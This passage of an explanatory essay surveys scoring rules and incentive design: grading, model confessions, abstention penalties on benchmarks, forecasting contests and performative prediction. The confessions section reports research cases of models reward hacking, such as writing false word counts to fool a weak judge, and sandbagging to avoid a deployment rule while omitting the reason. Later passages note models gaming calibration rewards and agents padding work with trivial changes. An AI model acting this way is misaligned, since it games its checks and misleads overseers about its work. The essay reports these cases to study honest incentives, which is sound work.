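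The teacher sets the testing probability so that a student who falsely reports a grade above the cutoff γ gets γ on average, which every student can get by being honest. For example, with a cutoff of 0.6 and no negative grades, the teacher tests a third of the students who report 0.9. A liar then gets 0.9 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. If liars who are tested could get −1 instead of 0, testing 16% would be enough.

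The drawback is that students below the cutoff get grades that are too high. Raising the cutoff reduces testing but inflates more grades. Meir and colleagues prove that no other mechanism can reduce both testing and grade inflation without harsher penalties, if honesty must be optimal and no honest student may be marked down. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, testing 20% of students keeps average inflation below 5% of the grade, even without negative grades.

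These rules break down if the test is noisy, because an honest student can have a bad day. Meir and colleagues then use a scoring rule. In the simplest version, a student who reports r is tested with probability r. Untested students receive r + 1/4, and tested students receive 2s − 3/4, where s is the test score. For a student whose true average is t, the expected grade is

(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + t² − (r − t)².

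The last term is the Brier score's penalty for misreporting, so r = t is best. The grade is a proper score only when averaged over tested and untested outcomes. However, if true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher still has to test half the students, and an honest student's expected grade can exceed their true score by up to 0.25. Variants that inflate grades less need more testing or larger penalties.

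### Confessions

A model's account of its own conduct also takes a lot of work to check. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training models to follow each answer with a "confession", which lists what the answer should have done and whether it did so. Another model judges the confession only for honesty, and the reward for the confession is separate from the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line.

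Keeping the answer's reward separate from the confession's matters for two reasons. If admitting a fault lowered the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to hide the fault. If the confession's reward also reinforced the answer, the model might learn to commit faults that are easy to confess, much as models trained on the Brier score alone learned to give worthless answers with a confidence of 0.

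The case for honest confessions rests on a comparison of probabilities rather than a theorem. Suppose a model can solve a programming problem 10% of the time but can fool the tests 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, an honest confession still earns more as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than 50% of the time. Barak and colleagues expect this to be common, because a model that cheated can show exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible one. The argument fails when the judge is more likely to accept a false denial than a true confession. It also assumes that the model knows what it did wrong, and confessions failed more often when the fault came from confusion.

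In one experiment, the same weak model judged both answers and confessions. The task was to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

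Barak and colleagues then compared confessions before and after a newer training run, using tests unlike the training tasks. Training made the model much more likely to name the objective it had failed when it had misbehaved, but made little difference when it hadn't. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out its reason, which was to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. A confession may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

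Asking a model for a self-report without training it to give one may add little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) found that a structured record produced alongside a model's answer mirrored the answer's prose. Training the model to report may also have a drawback, because it changes the same weights that produce the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in separate weights that are switched off while the model answers.

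When the reward ignores honesty, how honest a model becomes can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even with the random seed fixed, changing how the computer divided up each batch, which affects rounding, varied this share from 19% to 85%. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed answers made admissions more consistent, but models of this size then solved fewer puzzles.

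## Abstaining and choosing which questions to answer

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast gets the best expected score on any given question, but the rule doesn't determine which questions to answer. If a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5 to two events, honest forecasts have expected squared errors of 0.0475 and 0.25, which average 0.149. Skipping the second question lowers the average to 0.0475, even though the forecaster is still honest and has learned nothing.

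Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, calculate which questions are worth skipping to protect an average score. If a forecaster's squared error has averaged 0.09, they should expect any question with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to worsen that average, even if they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 is certain to worsen it, because the error will exceed 0.3², or 0.09, whichever way the question resolves. A forecaster with a better average can answer fewer questions without expecting to worsen it.

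### A penalty for wrong answers

Most tests of language models instead treat an abstention as a wrong answer, as the right-or-wrong rewards described earlier do, so a model scores better by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this is one reason models still state plausible falsehoods. Developers use test scores to choose their data, methods and models, so these tests can encourage guessing even if nobody uses them as rewards.

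"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users, and its rubric could still rank an abstention below a reply with factual errors. The paper attributes hallucination only partly to grading that rewards guessing. It also proves, in a simplified setting, that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts after pretraining is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data.

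Their remedy is a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where the designer chooses t. (He and colleagues' training reward, described earlier, has the same form.) An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above 0 exactly when p is above t, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain when it doesn't. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At t = 0, a wrong answer loses nothing, and the quiz measures ordinary accuracy.

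Some school exams use penalties like these. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists several Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add a recommendation that the question itself state the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, models that rarely abstain do best if it is low, and models that often abstain do best if it is high. Stating the penalty allows a single model to do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains.

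### Tests of the stated penalty

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it would average −0.56 per question, against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When the instructions said that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and answered 21.8% correctly against 20.2% for o4-mini.

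Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against false answers. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
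| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

*Average score on SimpleQA without and with the check.*

The check lowers ordinary accuracy for every model but raises the score when the question states a penalty. The gain in the middle column is weaker evidence because, when the instructions say to guess, the check picks the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the check raised all four models' scores even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty matters mainly because it lets the same model guess on one test and abstain on another.

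The four models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had average scores below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

The threshold also assumes a reliable evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes, the model should answer when its chance of passing, rather than its chance of being right, is above t. The language-model judge from Gupta and Joshi's review passes 83.8% of right answers and about a third of wrong ones, so with t = 0.5 the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds about 33%. With t = 0.3 it should answer even when it has no chance of being right, and with t = 0.9 it should abstain even when it is certain.

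### Adoption by benchmarks

Some evaluations already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and so sets t at 0.5. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge that cites their earlier paper, also penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which made the test, includes it in its overall index for ranking models. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, since they doubted that separate hallucination tests would change much.

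A net score can still favor a model that rarely abstains if the model knows enough. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place although it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. A model that gets 55% right and guesses wrongly on 88% of the rest nets about 15 points, while one that gets 36% right and guesses wrongly on half the rest nets 4. Later models abstain far more. Artificial Analysis lists a wrong-answer rate of 4%, measured the same way, for a version of Gemini 4.

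Penalizing wrong answers doesn't suit every task. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis noted that attempts that might fail are useful in programming, where someone can test the result. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real conversations, so even a model that responds well to stated penalties may have to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

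### From one threshold to all of them

A designer who doesn't know which threshold users will want can ask for a stated confidence q instead. Each user then keeps the answer if q is at least their own t and ignores it otherwise. To turn this into a reward, the designer imagines giving the model the quiz at every threshold at once. The model "answers" all the quizzes with t up to q and abstains from the others. If w(t) is the weight on the quiz with threshold t, the reward is

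- the integral of w(t) from 0 to q for a right answer
- minus the integral of w(t) · t/(1 − t) from 0 to q for a wrong one

Honesty is optimal because an honest model makes the correct decision on every quiz. A model whose answer has a 0.7 chance of being right should take the quizzes with thresholds below 0.7 and skip the rest. If it states 0.9, it also takes those between 0.7 and 0.9, where its expected score is negative, and if it states 0.5, it skips those between 0.5 and 0.7, where its expected score is positive.

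With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals give 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is Damani and colleagues' reward of correctness plus the Brier score. The weighted expected score on each quiz is 2(p − t), and integrating this over t from 0 to q gives p² − (p − q)², the same formula as before. The squared penalty for misreporting, (p − q)², is therefore the total weighted expected score lost by taking quizzes the model should have skipped or skipping ones it should have taken.

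Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach the same reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They rescale each quiz so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, where t is the quiz's threshold, and they weight all thresholds equally. Without the rescaling, penalties would be very large in quizzes with thresholds close to 1.

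Weighting the original quizzes equally gives a score of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to evaluate models rather than train them. All twelve models it tests averaged below zero on SimpleQA, so a user with a randomly chosen threshold would have done better ignoring the models than relying on their stated confidence. GPT-4o averaged −5.06 on a set of competition mathematics problems. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence scores about −3.6, so many of GPT-4o's wrong answers must have come with even higher confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies the same score to agents and reports large negative values for simple methods that gave almost maximum confidence to failed attempts.

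Tan and colleagues prove that this construction covers every reward that meets their conditions for ruling out deliberate wrong answers at low confidence, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. Deliberate wrong answers bring no advantage because a confidence of 0 skips every quiz and earns nothing, while a better chance of being right can only raise the best score available on each quiz.

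### Training with one threshold or with a confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues found a large difference between training on randomly chosen thresholds and training on stated confidence, although in theory the two teach the same skill. They first put a random threshold in each prompt and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the quiz as its reward. How often the model refused hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. They attribute this to noise from the constantly changing thresholds. The training algorithm, GRPO, may also have contributed, since its division by the group's standard deviation can cancel differences between penalties, as He and colleagues showed.

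Training on stated confidence, with a different algorithm, worked much better. On 100 very difficult mathematics problems, the model had an accuracy of 39.5% and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 36.1% and 0.79 after training on correctness alone. With a confidence cutoff of 0.5, it would have given a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78% of the problems, compared with 39% for the correctness-only model.

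The improvement carried over to SimpleQA, where the same measure rose from 14% for the original model to 54% for the trained one. However, the trained model could answer only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 94% by withholding every answer.

### Discouraging easy choices

Requiring forecasters to answer every question is the simplest way to stop them from picking easy ones. A forecaster who knows nothing about an event can still honestly state 0.5 or a historical average. Ordinary training already has this requirement, because the designer supplies the prompts and every output receives a reward. But the requirement suits probabilities better than text. A model that must name a date will sometimes name a false one, and Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore warnings of low confidence.

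Another option is to give skipped questions a default score. Under the Brier score, the default can't be 0, because no forecast scores above 0 and skipping would never score worse than answering. A default of −0.25 equals the score of a 0.5 forecast, whatever the outcome. An honest forecaster with belief p then expects to gain (p − 0.5)² by answering, which is never negative. More generally, the designer can score a skipped question as if the forecaster had reported some default probability d, which makes the expected gain from answering (p − d)². But if researching a question takes more effort than the expected gain is worth, the forecaster does better to skip it, and the designer gets no forecast on questions where beliefs would have ended up near the default.

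Comparing forecasters on the same question partly adjusts for its difficulty. If d is the crowd's forecast, the forecaster's expected advantage is again (p − d)². An honest answer never hurts in expectation if the designer adds up these advantages, but if the designer averages them over answered questions, forecasters should skip any question where their expected advantage is below their usual one. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a crowd that puts an event at 5% when one forecaster knows it won't happen. Correcting the crowd gains that forecaster 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen say good forecasters tend to average 0.05 or more, so a forecaster who wants to keep such an average would skip the question.

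Total scores create another problem if each forecaster is compared with the average of the others' scores instead of the score of their average forecast. Suppose two others forecast 0.4 and 0.8. Copying their average, 0.6, beats their average score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, because when forecasts differ, their average has a smaller squared error than they do on average. Someone who knows nothing can therefore gain points by copying the average on every question where others disagree.

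ForecastBench, a benchmark for systems that predict real events, adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. In a simple version of this adjustment, a statistical model represents each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's ease, and estimates both from everyone's results. Forecasters who answer different questions can then be compared, as long as their selections overlap enough. This removes the advantage of choosing questions that are easy for everyone, but forecasters can still raise their scores by choosing questions that are easy only for them. For example, a specialist in Norwegian politics who answers only questions on that subject might have almost no error where others have an average error of 0.25, and would be rated as highly skilled. This incentive is useful if the designer wants each question to reach the person who knows most about it, but it makes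 the scores a misleading measure of general ability.

### Agents that create their own questions

An agent can affect which questions arise as well as which it answers. For example, a programming agent might predict whether each of its changes will pass the tests. On a difficult change with a 0.5 chance of passing, its expected Brier score is −0.25. If it also makes nineteen trivial changes, each with a 0.99 chance of passing, its average expected score rises to about −0.02, although it is no better at predicting the difficult one.

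Adding up the scores reverses the incentive. Each uncertain prediction lowers the total, so the agent gains by making fewer changes or stopping early. If the designer adds 0.25 to every score to prevent this, the agent again gains by padding the work with trivial changes. The extra 0.25 would not affect incentives if the set of questions were fixed. Other strictly proper scores have the same problem, since none gives an honest forecaster the same expected score on every question.

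Damani and colleagues' Brier-only model is a documented case of something close to this. It wrote nonsense, which made it trivial to predict whether its answer was correct, when predicting that for a real attempt would have been hard.

The timing of outcomes can also determine which questions count. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against certain technology companies by a date several years away. A "yes" could earn points soon, but a "no" would count only at the deadline, when the forecaster expected not to care. This is the same as weighting the score by the outcome. Someone who believes the chance is 0.3 and gives a distant "no" a tenth of the weight of a "yes" does best by reporting about 0.81. A training set of only resolved questions can create a similar bias, because "will this happen by 2030?" can resolve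 before 2030 only if the answer is yes.

A designer can limit an agent's control over what it forecasts by fixing the question before the agent starts work, for example by asking once whether the whole task will succeed, and by scoring every such forecast on the same date. Training only the confidence estimate while the policy stays fixed, as described earlier, limits that control further. But the designer then can't teach the agent to choose actions whose results it can predict, which a cautious user would sometimes want.

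## Contests that pay only the best forecaster

Most forecasting contests reward only the top-ranked entrants. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that one large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is easier to administer. But an entrant who wants that prize maximizes their chance of having the highest score rather than their expected score.

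Suppose 101 people enter a contest to forecast a single event, all believing its probability is 0.6. If everyone reports 0.6, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1 in 101 chance of winning. If one entrant reports 1 and the others report 0.6, that entrant has the best score whenever the event happens, and so expects to win 60% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the entrant's expected Brier score from −0.24 to −0.40, but the lower score doesn't reduce the expected prize, because second place pays no more than last.

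If everyone reasons this way, nobody reports 0.6. Suppose 61 entrants report 1 and the other 40 report 0. Each then has about a 1% chance of winning, and nobody can gain by switching to the other report. Any report in between is certain to lose. The average report is 0.604, so the crowd is still informative, but the winner is no better a forecaster than anyone else.

A contest can even make it impossible for the best forecaster to win. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, describe an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses.

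More questions make large distortions less profitable. Suppose the 101 entrants forecast many independent events, each with a true probability of 0.6. One entrant always reports 0.7, and the others honestly report 0.6. The entrant reporting 0.7 beats the others if more than 65% of the events happen. The chance of that is 38% with 10 events, 13% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 1,000. Small distortions can remain profitable with many more questions. Always reporting 0.61 still wins 36% of the time with 1,000 events, although this distortion would help less if the other entrants didn't all agree.

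Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests with more varied entrants. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly and 16.2% of the time when distorting one forecast. In another, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0 or 1 at random were the most successful of four groups. Equally skilled forecasters who stayed honest reached the top five least often, behind even the unskilled.

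Real contestants do this too. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

### Caring about both score and rank

Many forecasters want to beat their rivals as well as get a good score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters who each receive a proper score plus a bonus for doing better than the other. In their model, a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

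A simple case shows how much. Suppose a forecaster believes p, reports q, and thinks the rival is equally likely to report any probability from 0 to 1. If the event happens, the higher report wins, so the chance of winning is q. If it doesn't, the lower report wins, and the chance is 1 − q. The overall chance of winning is therefore pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is the expected value of the linear score, the improper rule that rewards claiming certainty. With a Brier score plus a bonus b for winning, the best report is

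q = p + b(p − 0.5),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. A forecaster who believes 0.7 should report 0.8 if the bonus is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1.5 or more.

### Paying the difference between scores

Competition doesn't have to distort forecasts. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) propose paying each forecaster their own score minus the average of everyone else's. A forecaster's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so honesty still maximizes their expected payment. In the contest with 101 entrants, someone who reports 1 while the others report 0.6 would expect to lose 0.16 under this rule, whereas honestly reporting 0.6 would earn 0.

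These payments always add up to zero, so the organizer's budget is fixed. However, anyone who scores below average has to pay unless the organizer adds a subsidy, and there is still no single prize to advertise.

### Turning scores into chances of winning

Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but award it by lottery. They first prove that a contest without randomness can't make honesty strictly best. With one event and the other entrants' reports fixed, any report an entrant makes has one of four results: they win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Infinitely many reports are possible, so some must have the same result, and a forecaster who believes one of these loses nothing by reporting another.

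The obvious lottery, in which each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to their score, is improper. Suppose the score is 1 minus the squared error, a forecaster believes the event has probability 0.5, and the only rival reports 1. An honest forecaster wins with probability 0.75/1.75 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, an average of 0.71. Reporting 0.8 raises the average to 0.74. The lottery is improper because it divides the scores by their total, which depends on the outcome. An outcome-dependent divisor causes the same problem in skill scores and in GRPO's normalization.

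Their mechanism, ELF (short for Event Lotteries Forecasting), adds and subtracts instead:

1. Give each of the n entrants a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared error.
2. Start everyone with a 1/n chance of winning.
3. Add 1/n times the difference between the entrant's score and the average of the others' scores.
4. Draw the winner using these chances.

The chances add up to 1 because the differences cancel, and none is negative because no difference is below −1. An entrant's report affects only their own score in this formula, so the report that maximizes the expected score also maximizes the chance of winning. This is true even if the entrant thinks others know more. Attitudes to risk don't matter, since anyone who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning. In the contest with 101 entrants, if everyone else is honest, an honest report has a 0.99%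 chance of winning and a report of 1 has a 0.83% chance.

ELF favors accuracy only weakly. If the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.7 and 0.5, their expected scores differ by 0.04, so the more accurate one wins 52% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that ELF with a suitably scaled score can't be improved on. Under some technical conditions, any mechanism that sometimes picks the more accurate forecaster with a higher probability than ELF does must either give up strict incentives for honesty or sometimes favor the less accurate forecaster.

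With n entrants, the best forecaster's chance of winning is at most 2/n. A perfect forecaster competing against 100 people who are always certain and wrong would win less than 2% of the time. Averaging each entrant's chances over many questions keeps honest reporting the best strategy but doesn't raise this limit.

### A separate lottery for each question

The second mechanism, I-ELF, holds an ELF lottery for every question and gives the winner a point. Whoever has the most points wins the prize. More accurate forecasters win more lotteries on average, so with enough independent questions, the most accurate one almost certainly wins the prize.

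An honest report maximizes the chance of winning each point and reduces everyone else's chances equally. Any single point might decide the contest, so honesty also maximizes the chance of winning the prize. This argument treats each question separately, which requires an assumption that Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. A forecaster must believe that the outcome of one question and the other entrants' forecasts on it are independent of the outcome and forecasts on any other question. The forecaster may still believe that rivals are better informed.

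The assumption would fail for a set of questions about different states in the same election. In the extreme case, every question is a copy of the same event. With enough copies, the entrant with the best score on that event is almost certain to win the most lotteries, so I-ELF works like an ordinary contest. Reporting 1 on every copy would again win nearly 60% of the time in the contest with 101 entrants.

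### How many questions a contest needs

I-ELF may need many questions, because even a perfect forecaster wins at most a 2/n share of the points and a lucky rival can easily get ahead. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to n log n, whereas the original bound grew with n² log n.

They also propose a mechanism that needs far fewer questions when there are many entrants. It uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, to give each entrant a chance of winning proportional to

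e^(η × total score),

where η is a small positive number. When η is small, one question changes an entrant's chance only slightly, and the change is almost proportional to the score on that question. The incentive is therefore almost proper. Frongillo and colleagues prove that entrants always do worse by reporting a probability more than 4η from their belief.

| Mechanism | 100 entrants | 10,000 entrants |
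|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone were honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| I-ELF, original bound | 16 million | 258 billion |
| I-ELF, improved bound | 440,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 258,000 |

*Questions that are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, a winner whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.*

For multiplicative weights, these figures correspond to η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within 0.01 of beliefs. The figures are upper bounds, so fewer questions may be enough in practice. Still, the basketball contest that Landgraf won had 442 entrants and the equivalent of only 2,278 yes-or-no questions.

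Frongillo and colleagues assume that entrants see the events as independent and wouldn't change their minds after learning what others reported. Witkowski and colleagues show that the second assumption can matter, using an example with another mechanism from the literature. Honest reporting is optimal under that mechanism when the assumption holds, but a forecaster who puts the probability at 0.8 and knows that rivals have useful information does best to report 0.84.

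### Choosing a forecaster every round

Some systems choose a forecaster repeatedly, for example by following one of several experts each day. Regret measures how much worse the system does in total than the best single expert. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round approaches zero.

In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues achieve this with honest reporting, but only for experts who care solely about being chosen in the next round. An expert who also cares about later rounds might accept a lower chance of being chosen next for a better chance later. Frongillo and colleagues handle such experts with algorithms like multiplicative weights, though reports are then only approximately honest. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), the possible distortion under one such algorithm shrinks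 in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first mechanism to combine exact honesty with no regret for forward-looking experts. Before each round, the mechanism picks one expert at random for each past event. That expert receives a penalty point with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on how bad their forecast of the event was. The expert with the fewest points makes the next forecast. As in I-ELF, honesty is optimal if experts treat the events as independent.

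Requiring exact honesty seems to increase regret. With N experts over T rounds, regret grows roughly with √(TN), compared with √(T log N) for multiplicative weights. With 100 experts, √N is 10 and √(log N) is about 2. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any exactly honest mechanism must have a similar increase in regret, but they have no proof.

### Rules on forecasting platforms

In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen examined the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. Good Judgment Open rewarded rank by letting forecasters in the top 2% become eligible for the title "Superforecaster", which had some professional value. Metaculus tournaments paid money prizes to the top few forecasters.

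Sempere and Lawsen also found that the scores on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell were improper even for forecasters who didn't care about rank. Both sites averaged a forecaster's daily scores while a question was open, so each day counted more if the question resolved early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and can't happen after that, but the question stays open for a year if it doesn't happen. The first two weeks then count 26 times as much if the event happens, and an initial report of 74% maximizes the expected score. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and that its private platform for Superforecasters used a proper score.

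Metaculus avoids this by scoring the time between a question's early resolution and its planned closing date as zero, so each day has the same weight whatever happens. But competition there may discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. Eight of its ten highest-ranked forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster reported commenting less because sharing wasn't rewarded, especially in tournaments with prizes.

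Metaculus changed how it awards prizes in March 2024. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's rank now depends on their total Peer score. The Peer score for a question is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score and the average log score of the other forecasters. This score is Kilgour and Gerchak's payment on a different scale, but the prize money is proportional to the square of the total, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that prizes proportional to the total itself would have spread the money too thinly. When applied to past tournaments, squaring gave the best forecaster an average of 21% of the money, compared with 41% under the previous rule.

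Squaring brings back some of the incentive to gamble. Suppose a forecaster and everyone else believe that the event in the last question has a probability of 0.7. An honest report leaves the forecaster's total unchanged. Reporting 0.9 adds 25 points if the event happens and subtracts 110 if it doesn't. For someone with 600 points, this lowers the expected square of the total by 4%. For someone with 50 points, it raises the expected square by 58%, because a negative total counts as zero. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, which is reasonable for forecasters well above zero but less so for those near it. Anyone who cares mainly about rank still has the original incentive to exaggerate.

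### AI systems in the Metaculus Cup

Companies that sell AI forecasts have reason to care about rank, because only one entrant can advertise a win. In October 2026, AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. The standings were close on August 20, when a bot led with 661 points and two people followed with 621 and 588, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Had those scores been final, the squared rule would have paid the leader only 13% more than second place.

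First place in a large field also depends partly on luck, so comparing groups measures relative skill better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate Metaculus comparison over the same summer, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Four of the professionals each outscored every bot.

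### Selection by rank in machine learning

Landgraf's entry shows that people will design a model to win a leaderboard rather than to be accurate. The contest also let each participant submit two models, so someone could have predicted a different winner of a close game with each. The closest effect demonstrated in training is the overconfidence caused by GRPO's normalization, which rewards only the higher-scoring output in groups of two.

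Best-of-n selection, in which a developer samples several outputs and keeps the best, should cause a similar problem if the developer chooses forecasts after the outcome is known. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and a model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8. With many samples, the best-scoring forecast will be close to 0.8 if the event happens and close to 0.6 if it doesn't. The chosen forecasts average 0.74, and none is near 0.7. A model trained to imitate them would learn to make more extreme forecasts. This prediction comes from arithmetic, not an experiment.

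Population-based training, which trains several models at once and periodically replaces the worst with modified copies of the best, might also favor models that take risks. Each model's rank usually depends on many examples, which should keep the effect small if the examples are independent. The effect would be larger for models ranked on a few dozen forecasts about the same month's news, where one surprising event could settle many of the questions.

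## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example from Oesterheld and colleagues, announcing a probability of p changes the chance of a run to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing 0.5 makes the chance 0.48, and announcing 0.8 makes it 0.82. Only announcements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 equal the chance they produce.

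For a performative prediction like this one, a fixed point is a probability p that is still accurate after it is announced, so f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues treat this as the standard of honesty, because a forecaster who has just announced p believes the probability is f(p).

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that an accurate public forecast must exist if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in their survey *Performative Prediction*. If f(p) is the probability of an event when the published forecast is p, the forecast is accurate when f(p) = p. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, a continuous f must meet this condition for some p. If the response jumps, there may be no accurate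 forecast. For example, if drivers avoid a road when the forecast probability of a jam is at least 0.5, the actual probability might be 0.2 for those forecasts and 0.8 for lower ones, so none would match.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning, distinguishes two goals. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have scored better on the outcomes that this one produced. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction would score better when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. Under a strictly proper score, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points, where p = f(p), because when f(p) is held constant, only reporting f(p) gives the best expected score.

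In the bank example, the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of −0.09, and the one at 0.6 has −0.24. The highest expected score, −0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore make a run very likely, even though it could have announced 0.1 and been accurate.

### Why a proper score rewards the shift

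The expected Brier score for announcing p is

−f(p)(1 − f(p)) − (p − f(p))².

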